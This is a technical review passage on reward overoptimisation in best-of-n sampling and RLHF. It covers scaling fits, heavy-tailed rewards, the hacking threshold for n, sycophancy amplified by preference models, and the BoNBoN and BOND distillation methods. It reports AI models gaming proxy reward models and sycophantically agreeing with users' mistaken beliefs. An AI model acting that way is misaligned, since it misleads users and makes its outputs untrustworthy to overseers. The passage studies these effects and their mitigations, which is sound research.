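To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers from a 4-billion-parameter model for each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the resulting 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy achieved.

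The table shows how well four formulas fit the results for the smallest proxy. R² is the share of the variation in the peak gold score that a formula explains.

| Peak gold score rises in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. For this proxy, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, but √(log M) fits the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. When the team added realistic noise to the labels, which reversed about a third of them, R² for √(log M) fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M became a slightly better fit for the smallest proxy.

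These experiments update the 2022 study's best-of-n results more than its reinforcement learning results. Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal RLHF policy by giving each of the 8,192 answers to a prompt a weight that grew exponentially with its proxy score. They found much the same pattern as with best-of-n. This approximation leaves out the effects that made PPO differ from best-of-n in 2022, which were unstable training and policy changes that increased KL without raising the proxy score.

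The formula also levels off when K exceeds what the data can support, while real gold scores often fall. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so it is right on average even for the answers it ranks highest. Optimising further against it would help little but do no harm. Trained reward models lack this property, and the 2022 law with its β term still better describes what happens past the peak.

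### Rewards with heavy tails

With a heavy-tailed reward model, a few answers score far above the rest. The FAR.AI analysis described earlier showed that a KL penalty can fail in this situation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the proxy reward that best-of-n can reach in the same situation.

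Suppose the probability that a score exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−t^θ). Normal distributions have θ = 2, and values below 1 count as heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can raise the average proxy reward by at most a constant times

(log n)^(1/θ)

when n is large. Going from 64 samples to 4,096 doubles log n. If gains follow this rate, they grow by a factor of 1.4 with normal tails and by a factor of 4 with θ = 1/2. Even the larger gain is finite, whereas a limit on KL alone can allow any gain at all. The difference arises because best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely.

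Developers can give reinforcement learning a similar safeguard by replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on answers whose probability has risen by a very large factor. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over answers from the new policy. In the earlier example, where the probability of a worthless answer rises from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the order-2 Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats.

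Zhang and colleagues compared KL and Rényi penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 2 becomes 256. With the KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

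These powers preserve the order of the scores, so they would not have changed any of best-of-n's choices. Relying only on order protects best-of-n against exaggerated scores but not against wrong rankings. If the faulty answers rank at the top, best-of-n will select them more often as n grows, and a limit on the proxy reward does not limit how bad they can be.

It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy on purpose and note that common open-source reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a policy to find strings of tokens that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty again allowed heavier tails than the Rényi penalties did, so optimisation can produce extreme scores that don't appear on ordinary prompts.

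### Choosing n

A developer who uses best-of-n can avoid overoptimisation by not raising n past the point where the true reward starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and gives a method for finding it.

Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at score quantile u. The average true reward under best-of-n is the integral of n·u^(n−1)·r(u), as for any behaviour, and its slope is zero when

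∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

Suppose a sample's true reward is r(u) = u − u^256, where u is its percentile under the proxy, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. The true reward rises almost linearly with u up to about the 98th percentile, then falls to zero at u = 1. The average true reward under best-of-n is n/(n+1) − n/(n+256), which is highest at n = 16.

| n | Average true reward |
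|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.78 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 |

In this example, errors in the top 2% of the ranking are enough to make best-of-1,024 much worse than no selection.

To apply the method, a developer needs true-reward scores for a sample of answers. These could come from people or from a judge model that is too expensive to run on every query. Khalaf and colleagues treat this as a one-time calibration, but r(u) depends on the base model and the scorer, so a developer who fine-tunes the model or replaces the scorer should repeat the calibration.

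Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The theorem as stated is too general and needs further conditions, for example that r(u) itself turns just once. As a counterexample, suppose an answer is good if it lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The share of good answers rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% at n = 45, and climbs back to 63% at n = 1,000. A developer should therefore check a wide range of n before settling on the first peak.

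Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using small proxies trained on labels from a larger reward model. When the true reward rose and then fell, they could stop at the peak. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best policy was the base model with no selection.

OpenAI's researchers also tested a softer form of selection, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). A small λ makes the choice almost random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In one test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the top 5%. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. A developer can therefore draw many answers without relying too much on the highest score.

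A smaller n also limits how far selection can amplify a rare behaviour. But the developer chooses n to maximise the true reward as they measure it. If that measure doesn't penalise praise, the chosen n may still make praise far more common than in the base model.

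## Sycophantic answers under selection by a preference model

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when it is false or unhelpful. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, best-of-n sampling with the preference model used to train Claude 2 made one kind of sycophancy more common and two other kinds less common. Later work found that when a user states a mistaken belief, public reward models give agreement a higher average score than correction on about 30–40% of prompts. Selection increases sycophancy on those prompts and reduces it on the others, which may explain the mixed results in the 2023 study.

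### Three kinds of sycophancy and two scorers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

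They then measured three kinds of sycophancy under best-of-n. In the feedback test, a user says they like or dislike an argument and asks for comments. GPT-4 judges whether the comments are more positive than those the model gives when the user states no opinion. Feedback sycophancy is how much more often this happens when the user likes the argument than when they dislike it. Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy on factual questions when the user tentatively offers a view. In the mimicry test, the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats the wrong name without giving the right one.

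Sharma and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They then selected the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 answers using Claude 2's preference model, a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

A "non-sycophantic" scorer was made from the same preference model for comparison. Its input began with a short exchange, placed before the conversation to be scored, in which the user asks for an honest answer that ignores the user's own opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees. Both scorers chose among answers from the same base model.

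### Why one kind rose and two fell

With the ordinary scorer, feedback sycophancy rose as n increased, while answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. The team's online summary, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, calls the fall surprising. The non-sycophantic scorer consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the ordinary one. The study charts these rates but does not list them.

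Under the quantile rule, the result depends on how common sycophancy is among the highest-scoring answers, regardless of the average score sycophantic answers receive. The rule applies directly to mimicry, which is a simple rate. The mimicry rate fell, so analyses naming the wrong poet were rarer near the top of the ranking than among the base model's answers as a whole.

The other two measures compare answers to different prompts, so the rule applies to each prompt separately. A scorer that favoured warm comments in general could make feedback more positive whether or not the user liked the argument, without changing the difference between the two cases. But feedback sycophancy rose, which suggests that the top-ranked comments depended on what the user had said about the argument.

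The preference data probably explain the split. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, part of the training data for the Claude 2 preference model, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also raised that chance.

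When a question has a known answer or a poem has a known author, the scorer's preference for truth conflicts with its preference for sycophancy, and the preference for truth can win. An argument has no single correct review, so the preference for truth counts less against a sycophantic one. Sharma and colleagues suggest only that sycophancy is one of several features the scorer rewards, and they did not test the more specific explanation given here.

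The ordinary scorer reduced mimicry, but the non-sycophantic scorer reduced it more with the same base model, so a fall in sycophancy doesn't show that the scorer is unbiased.

### A mild preference at large n

No feature in the preference data changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. To see how much effect a preference this small could have, suppose that 20% of the base model's answers are sycophantic and that the scorer ranks a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one 56% of the time. The table shows how often best-of-n sampling selects a sycophantic answer with three scorers that fit this description.

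| How the scorer favours sycophancy | n = 2 | n = 32 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus, scores with a long upper tail (Gumbel) | 22% | 24% | 24% |
| Small bonus, normally distributed scores | 22% | 28% | 35% |
| 12% of sycophantic answers outrank everything, the rest get no bonus | 22% | 62% | >99.9% |

In the first row, very high scores are common enough among the other answers that a small bonus rarely changes which answer is selected, however large the batch. With normal scores, very high scores are rarer, and the same bonus has a larger effect as n grows. In the last row, the scorer gives most sycophantic answers no bonus or penalty but greatly overrates a few, perhaps the most persuasive ones.

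Sharma and colleagues tested much stronger selection on 266 common misconceptions, which they divided into eight levels of difficulty. The preference model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. These figures probably overstate its preference for ordinary sycophantic answers, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 according to another preference model, and the corrections were not selected this way. The bare corrections also lacked detail, which scorers may reward for its own sake.

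In a second test, the base model was prompted to be sycophantic, and different scorers each chose from 4,096 of its answers per misconception. The Claude 2 preference model reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions the answer it chose was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always picks a truthful answer if there is one.

At least one truthful answer was therefore available for about 75% of these misconceptions, but in about two-thirds of those cases the preference model scored another answer above every truthful one. The model generating the answers had been told to be sycophantic, so truthful answers may have been very rare in the batch. If there were four among 4,096, the best of the four would have to outscore more than 4,000 sycophantic answers, which is much harder than winning slightly more than half of one-to-one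 comparisons.

Better human labels might not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues showed pairs of answers to crowd-workers, who could not look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but they did so less reliably for harder misconceptions.

### Selection compared with RL training

Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model. They repeated the measurement with an older 52-billion-parameter model, trained against a different preference model.

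| Optimisation | Feedback | Answer | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, Claude 2 preference model | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| RL training of Claude 2, same preference model | Rose | No rise | Rose |
| RL training of the 52-billion-parameter model | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose in all three cases. Mimicry fell under best-of-n but rose during RL training, even though both used scores from the same preference model.

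The difference could come from the method. RL changes the model's weights, so a habit of agreement that earned reward on other training prompts could spread to questions about poems. But the starting models also differed. Best-of-n used the helpful-only Claude 1.3, while RL began from an early version of Claude 2, and the same scorer may have ranked that model's answers differently.

The amount of optimisation wasn't matched either. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, and RL often goes much further. A cleaner test would run best-of-n on the model RL starts from and compare the two methods at the same average score.

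Claude 2 was already sycophantic when RL began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed, and that the preference model did not discourage sycophancy strongly enough for RL to remove it.

### Later tests of the mechanism

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of the quantile rule for any behaviour. Best-of-n changes the behaviour's rate by

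n × Cov(behaviour, u^(n−1)),

where the covariance is taken over the base model's answers and u is again the score quantile. For ideal RLHF, a similar formula holds with e^(score/β) in place of u^(n−1). When the KL penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. With a weaker penalty, the highest scores matter more, and they can reverse the direction.

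In one of their examples, every answer that agrees with the user scores 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 99% score 0 and an excellent 1% score 10. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.1. If half of the base model's answers agree, best-of-8 raises agreement to 96%. Best-of-1,000 lowers it to 0.7%, because a batch that large almost always contains an excellent correction.

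Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar shares for all three reward models.

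They then ran best-of-n on a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the average score favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. This confirms the predicted direction on new answers and may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed results.

An average over all prompts can hide a rise in sycophancy on some prompts and a fall on others. If selection raised sycophancy from 40% to 70% on 35% of prompts and lowered it from 40% to 25% on the rest, the overall rate would only change from 40% to about 41%.

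The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instructions to agree may also have made the answers more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. They also found more sycophancy in a PPO-trained version of the language model than in its supervised starting point. Both were existing open-source models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution.

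The theory also explains how human judgements can create the bias. For a reward model that fits people's choices exactly, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. This gap can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower than that of corrections. With a large n, selection almost never returns the bad answers, so the 90% that people mildly prefer can still increase sycophancy.

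A separate question is how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Sycophancy fell in four others and stayed the same in one, and the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

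Much of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On a benchmark of social advice, supervised fine-tuning raised one model's sycophancy rate from 41.2% to 76.6%, and preference training then lowered it to 74.2%. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's rate on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

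These results are consistent with the quantile rule, which allows changes in either direction. But they are evidence against preference training being the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. The three models were trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the results are weaker evidence about PPO or best-of-n with a biased scorer.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that sycophancy can grow with the amount of preference data even when the data are neutral. In one experiment, a selection method picked the 25,000 pairs it predicted would teach the most sycophancy. Training on them raised sycophancy by less than 3% compared with a random 25,000, and removing them from the data did not reduce it. If sycophancy comes from small effects spread over many ordinary comparisons,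 a developer can't remove it by deleting the worst ones.

### Correcting the scorer

The simplest remedy is to put a request for honesty in front of the conversation before scoring it, as Sharma and colleagues did for their comparison. This requires no training and reduced sycophancy in their experiments, but on the misconceptions the scorer given this request did only somewhat better than the ordinary scorer and much worse than the ideal one.

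Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, changed the score itself. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. The new score was

original score − λ × (probe's sycophancy score).

λ was set so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original score among answers to the same prompt. The original score therefore still had more influence on which answer won.

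Papadatos and Freedman tested the method on feedback about 300 poems, with n up to 32. They used a different language model and UltraRM, a public reward model with 13 billion parameters. Feedback sycophancy rose with n under the original score, as it had for Sharma and colleagues, but fell under the corrected score. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. They left its effect on general answer quality to future work.

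Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops ideal RLHF from making agreement more common than in the base model. On prompts where the user is wrong, it subtracts from the score of every agreeing answer

β × log(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(score/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. If this number is negative, no correction is needed. When agreement simply adds one point to every score, the penalty is exactly one point. The team did not test the correction, and it relies on a detector that can recognise agreement even when the model only implies it. It is also specific to RLHF. Best-of-n depends on ranks, so the same penalty could leave too much agreement at the top of the ranking or remove more than necessary.

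Another proposal replaces the preference model's judgement with a comparison among the sampled answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that rewards answers for being more common in a group than the group predicted. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than a truthful one if the group is large and the other answers are truthful. This theorem only compares expected rewards and does not prove that training will lead to truthful answers.

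## BoNBoN and BOND: training a model to answer as best-of-n would

BoNBoN and BOND are two methods for training a language model so that one answer from it resembles the best of n answers from the original model. Each did better than the standard methods in its own tests. In principle, developers can repeat this training. Four rounds of imitating best-of-4 would have the same effect as best-of-256, which raises a behaviour that the scorer always prefers from 1% of answers to 92%.

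The usual reason for this training is to avoid the computation of generating n answers for every query, but avoiding delay can matter as much. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a voice system, which, using best-of-n, cannot start speaking until it has generated and scored every complete candidate.

### A win rate of n/(n+1)

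Suppose a program draws n answers for best-of-n and then one more from the base model, to compare with the winner. All n + 1 answers come from the same distribution, so without ties each has a probability of 1/(n+1) of scoring highest. The extra answer beats the winner only if it has the highest score of all. Best-of-n therefore has a win rate of

n/(n + 1),

which is 67% at n = 2, 80% at n = 4 and 98.5% at n = 64.

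These wins are measured with the same scorer that selected the answers. In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time, because their judgements often differed from the reward model's scores.

The win rate depends on how we count ties. Gui and colleagues show that n/(n+1) lies between the win rate that counts ties as losses and the one that counts them as wins. The two rates differ by at most n times the probability that two independent base-model answers are identical. This difference is negligible for long answers, but for the coin-flip model at n = 64, the win rate is 50% if ties count as losses and almost 100% if they count as wins. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate, just as the KL formula is an upper bound on the divergence.

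### Why no policy does much better

An answer at score quantile u beats a share u of the base model's answers, so a policy's win rate is the average quantile of its answers. To find the highest win rate for a given KL divergence, we can therefore solve the RLHF problem with the quantile in place of the score. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c allows more divergence. Gui and colleagues derive its win rate,

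1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

and its divergence,

c × (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

The table uses these formulas to compare best-of-n with the best possible policy at the same divergence.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, at 0.9 percentage points. It shrinks quickly because the two policies weight the top of the ranking in almost the same way. Best-of-n multiplies probabilities by n·u^(n−1), and u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1)·log u). Near u = 1, log u is close to u − 1, so this factor is nearly exponential in u, as the optimal policy's factor is. The two factors differ more for low-ranked answers, but at large n neither policy returns many of those. They still matter at n = 2, where best-of-2 almost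 never returns the worst answers, while the optimal policy keeps them at about a quarter of their original probability and puts a little more probability on the best answers than best-of-2 does.

The optimal policy for ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty instead scales each answer's probability in proportion to e^(score/β). That policy has the highest average score for its divergence, but its win rate can be much lower than that of best-of-n at the same divergence. Suppose that 1% of answers score 5 and the scores of the rest differ very slightly from zero. With β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy gives a 5-point answer 60% of the time and has a divergence of 2.1 nats, the same as best-of-21.

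| Policy | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal RLHF, β = 1 | 3.0 | 79% |
| Best-of-21 | 0.95 | 95% |

RLHF uses its whole divergence to favour the 1% of answers with a large lead, while best-of-21 also avoids the lower half of the ranking. Which is better depends on whether a five-point lead means anything. Gui and colleagues argue that when a developer knows the reward only through comparisons, only the order of the answers is meaningful, and the win rate is the natural measure. They accept that it is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, because it counts narrow and large wins equally.

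### BoNBoN: learning from the best and worst answers

To train a model towards the best-of-n distribution, Gui and colleagues draw n answers to each prompt from the base model, rank them, and keep the best and the worst. The simplest use of this data is supervised fine-tuning on the best answers. With unlimited data, this would reproduce best-of-n exactly, but in their experiments it improved only marginally on the base model.

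Training on pairs learns more from the same samples. For each pair, the method looks at how much training has raised the log probability of the best answer relative to the worst, and pushes that number towards a target. The target is the average value under true best-of-n, which Gui and colleagues show to be

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

At n = 8 this is about 18 nats, of which nearly 17 come from making the worst answer less likely and 1.2 from making the best one more likely.

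Training on the pair objective alone can lower the probability of both answers, as long as it lowers the worst answer's probability more. The lost probability has to go to other text, and in practice it tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the supervised objective, which keeps the best answers likely, and weighting the two so that they contribute roughly equally.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using about 107,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the Reddit summarisation posts. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. They ran both methods on the original pairs, and also on pairs made from the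 best and worst of eight new answers.

On the dialogues, BoNBoN with n = 8 won about 85% of comparisons with the base model, close to the theoretical 88.9%. DPO and IPO could reach a similar win rate, but they changed the answers much more, in some cases almost doubling their average length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect the change in length. Gui and colleagues see an advantage in BoNBoN never having to estimate or penalise the divergence, since a model can exploit errors in such an estimate.

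A public reward model both ranked the training answers and judged the results, so the 85% measures how well BoNBoN imitates selection by that reward model, not whether people would prefer the answers. The baselines leave out PPO and every other method that generates new answers during training. Gui and colleagues suggest that the known advantage of such methods over DPO may be artificial, but leave a direct comparison to future work.

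### BOND: matching the distribution during training

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that kind of comparison in *BOND* (2025). Their method generates new answers throughout training and moves the model towards the best-of-n distribution by reducing the KL divergence between the two in both directions.

To reduce the divergence from best-of-n to the model, the program fine-tunes the model on selected answers. This teaches the model to cover everything best-of-n might return, but can leave it too spread out. To reduce the divergence from the model to best-of-n, the program uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. This concentrates the model on the most likely good answers, but can reduce its variety. On a news summarisation task, an equal mixture of the two methods reduced both divergences.

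The reward in the reinforcement learning part is essentially the log of an answer's score quantile. This is the only reward for which ideal RLHF and best-of-n coincide, with β = 1/(n−1). Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the very top raises it by only 0.7. Training therefore does more to remove bad answers than to find outstanding ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the method is harder to exploit than standard RLHF, both for this reason and because the reward depends only on an answer's rank.

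Measuring a quantile accurately takes many samples from the base model. J-BOND, the practical version, uses only two samples, drawn from an "anchor", a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow those of the model being trained. A new answer receives a penalty of log 16, or 2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and no penalty otherwise. A median answer loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.69, exactly the log-quantile penalty for a median answer. J-BOND also fine-tunes the model on the better of the two anchor answers.

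Sessa and colleagues used Gemma models to compare J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. They ran REINFORCE with four KL penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given divergence than any of these runs. The table gives the scores of the best 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from each method.

| Test | Standard RLHF (REINFORCE) | J-BOND |
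|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| MATH, competition problems | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Judged against Mistral 7B v2, scale −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the judged quality of the answers hardly differed. Sessa and colleagues describe the improvements as significant without giving error margins, and choosing the best of several checkpoints can make either method look better than it is. The comparison also covers only one RLHF algorithm, on models that were small by 2024 standards.

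### Four rounds of best-of-4

J-BOND imitates only best-of-2 of the anchor, but the anchor keeps improving, so the effect of selection compounds. The best of n answers from the original model has a quantile below u, measured against that model's answers, with probability u^n. If a new model reproduces that distribution exactly, the best of n of its answers has a quantile below u with probability (u^n)^n. M rounds of best-of-n, each imitated exactly, therefore give the same distribution as best-of-n^M from the original model.

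The table applies this to praise, with a scorer that always ranks responses with praise above those without it. The starting per-sample rates are the original 1% and the 2% that light fine-tuning produced.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Rate, starting at 1% | Rate, starting at 2% | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 14.9% | 27.6% | 1.84 |
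| 3 | 64 | 47.4% | 72.6% | 3.17 |
| 4 | 256 | 92.4% | 99.4% | 4.55 |

(The last column measures the divergence from the model at the start of the first round.)

Training directly on best-of-256 would take 256 samples for each prompt, while the four rounds take 16 in total. Each round's model diverges from its predecessor by 0.64 nats, so the change looks modest to a developer who compares only those two models. The four divergences add up to 2.5 nats, but the final model diverges from the original by 4.5 nats.

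Selection at inference compounds with training in the same way. If a developer trains a model once on best-of-4 and then deploys it with best-of-64, the result is again best-of-256. The training alone raises the rate of praise from 1% to 3.9%, which a small test could miss. But with best-of-64 in deployment, it raises the rate users see from 47% to 92%.

Sessa and colleagues tested repeated rounds on the summarisation task by updating the anchor every 1,000 training steps. Models trained once towards best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped improving, while those trained in repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 continued to gain reward. At a given divergence, both methods gave essentially the same reward, as the theory predicts. The researchers did not track how often any particular behaviour appeared.

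### What goes wrong between rounds

The shortfall from imperfect imitation also compounds over repeated rounds. BoNBoN aimed at best-of-8, but its win rate of about 85% is what exact best-of-5.7 would give. If each round of best-of-4 achieved only as much as best-of-3, four rounds would equal best-of-81 instead of best-of-256, and praise would reach 56% instead of 92%.

Repeated rounds of training do not turn a weak preference into a strong one. With the faint preference described earlier, where praise appears in 2% of the highest-scoring answers, four perfect rounds raise the rate of praise to 1.6%, 1.9%, 1.97% and then 1.99%. The scorer and the original model set the 2% ceiling, so only changing one of them can move it.

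Such a change can easily happen in training, because updating the weights can do more than reweight the original model's answers. Later rounds may then contain answers that the scorer was not trained on and overrates. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually leads to overoptimisation, and J-BOND has no fixed n at which to stop. The developer has to use a measure other than the training reward to decide when to end the run, or train a new scorer between rounds.

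Loss of variety can also stop the compounding. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically improves a model's single answers but reduces their diversity, which lowers pass@k. The next round of selection then has less to choose from. A rare behaviour can disappear if none of the training samples contains it.

Some evidence from robot control suggests that training a policy to imitate best-of-n selection can fail even when the selection itself works. In *FASTER* (2026), a policy trained to copy the highest-scoring of n sampled actions performed substantially worse than the paper's own method, which filters candidates before generating them in full. According to the paper, this happened because the scorer kept changing, and so did the actions the policy was trained to copy. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) trained a policy to produce high-scoring actions in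 one step and compared it with best-of-n selection on simulated tasks.

| Task | Best-of-n selection | Trained one-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 96% | 96%, but slower to learn |
| Tool Hang | 91% | No setting worked |
| Puzzle (4×4) | 40% | Peaked near 30%, then declined |

In these experiments the scorer was learning at the same time as the policy. Language model developers usually hold the reward model fixed during a round, so the instability may be less severe in their training.

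A developer who intends to keep selection at inference can train for it directly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of imitation makes a model only as good as best-of-n from the starting model. It describes an alternative, inference-aware fine-tuning, which keeps n fixed and improves the answer that best-of-n will return. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, because a risky answer does little harm when the scorer can discard it. Single answers from the model are therefore even less representative of what users will see.

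### The dispute over optimality

The near-optimality result assumes that the same scorer selects the answers and determines which ones win. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that best-of-n is suboptimal for the average true reward when the scorer is imperfect. Sriraman and Block replied at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory that it is optimal for the true win rate. The results are compatible because the two papers measure success and the scorer's errors differently.

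Huang and colleagues assume that the scorer's mean squared error is small on the base model's answers, but the scorer can still make large errors on rare answers. Suppose that 3 answers in 64 have a true reward of 0.04 but get a score just above 0.5, and that all others have a true reward and a score of 0.5. The root mean squared error is only 0.1. A single base-model answer has an average true reward of 0.48, but best-of-64 returns one of the overrated answers 95% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.06. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses a similar construction to prove that the loss can grow at least in proportion to the scorer's error times √n, so four times as many samples can double it.

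In this example, a developer could avoid the loss by setting n = 1. But finding rare good answers requires a large n, which also finds rare overrated ones. Huang and colleagues prove that, because of this conflict, best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable average reward even when the developer tunes n. Their alternative penalises the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL when an answer is made much more likely. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) explain in *Best-of-Tails* that, under this penalty, an answer's weight rises only linearly with its score. In the example, a lead of a fraction of a point would barely change the probabilities, and the average true reward would stay near 0.48.

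Sriraman and Block object that squared error is an odd way to judge a scorer for best-of-n. Doubling every score changes the squared error but none of the choices. They assume instead that the scorer rarely disagrees with the true reward about which of two random base-model answers is better. If ε is the rate of disagreement, best-of-n falls short of a target policy's win rate by at most a constant times

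n·ε·log(1/ε) + E,

where E is the part of the target's probability that exceeds n/log(1/ε) times the base model's. The first term grows with n, as selection finds more of the answers that the scorer misjudges. The second shrinks, as larger batches make it easier to find the answers that the target policy favours. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method which only samples and scores can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor.

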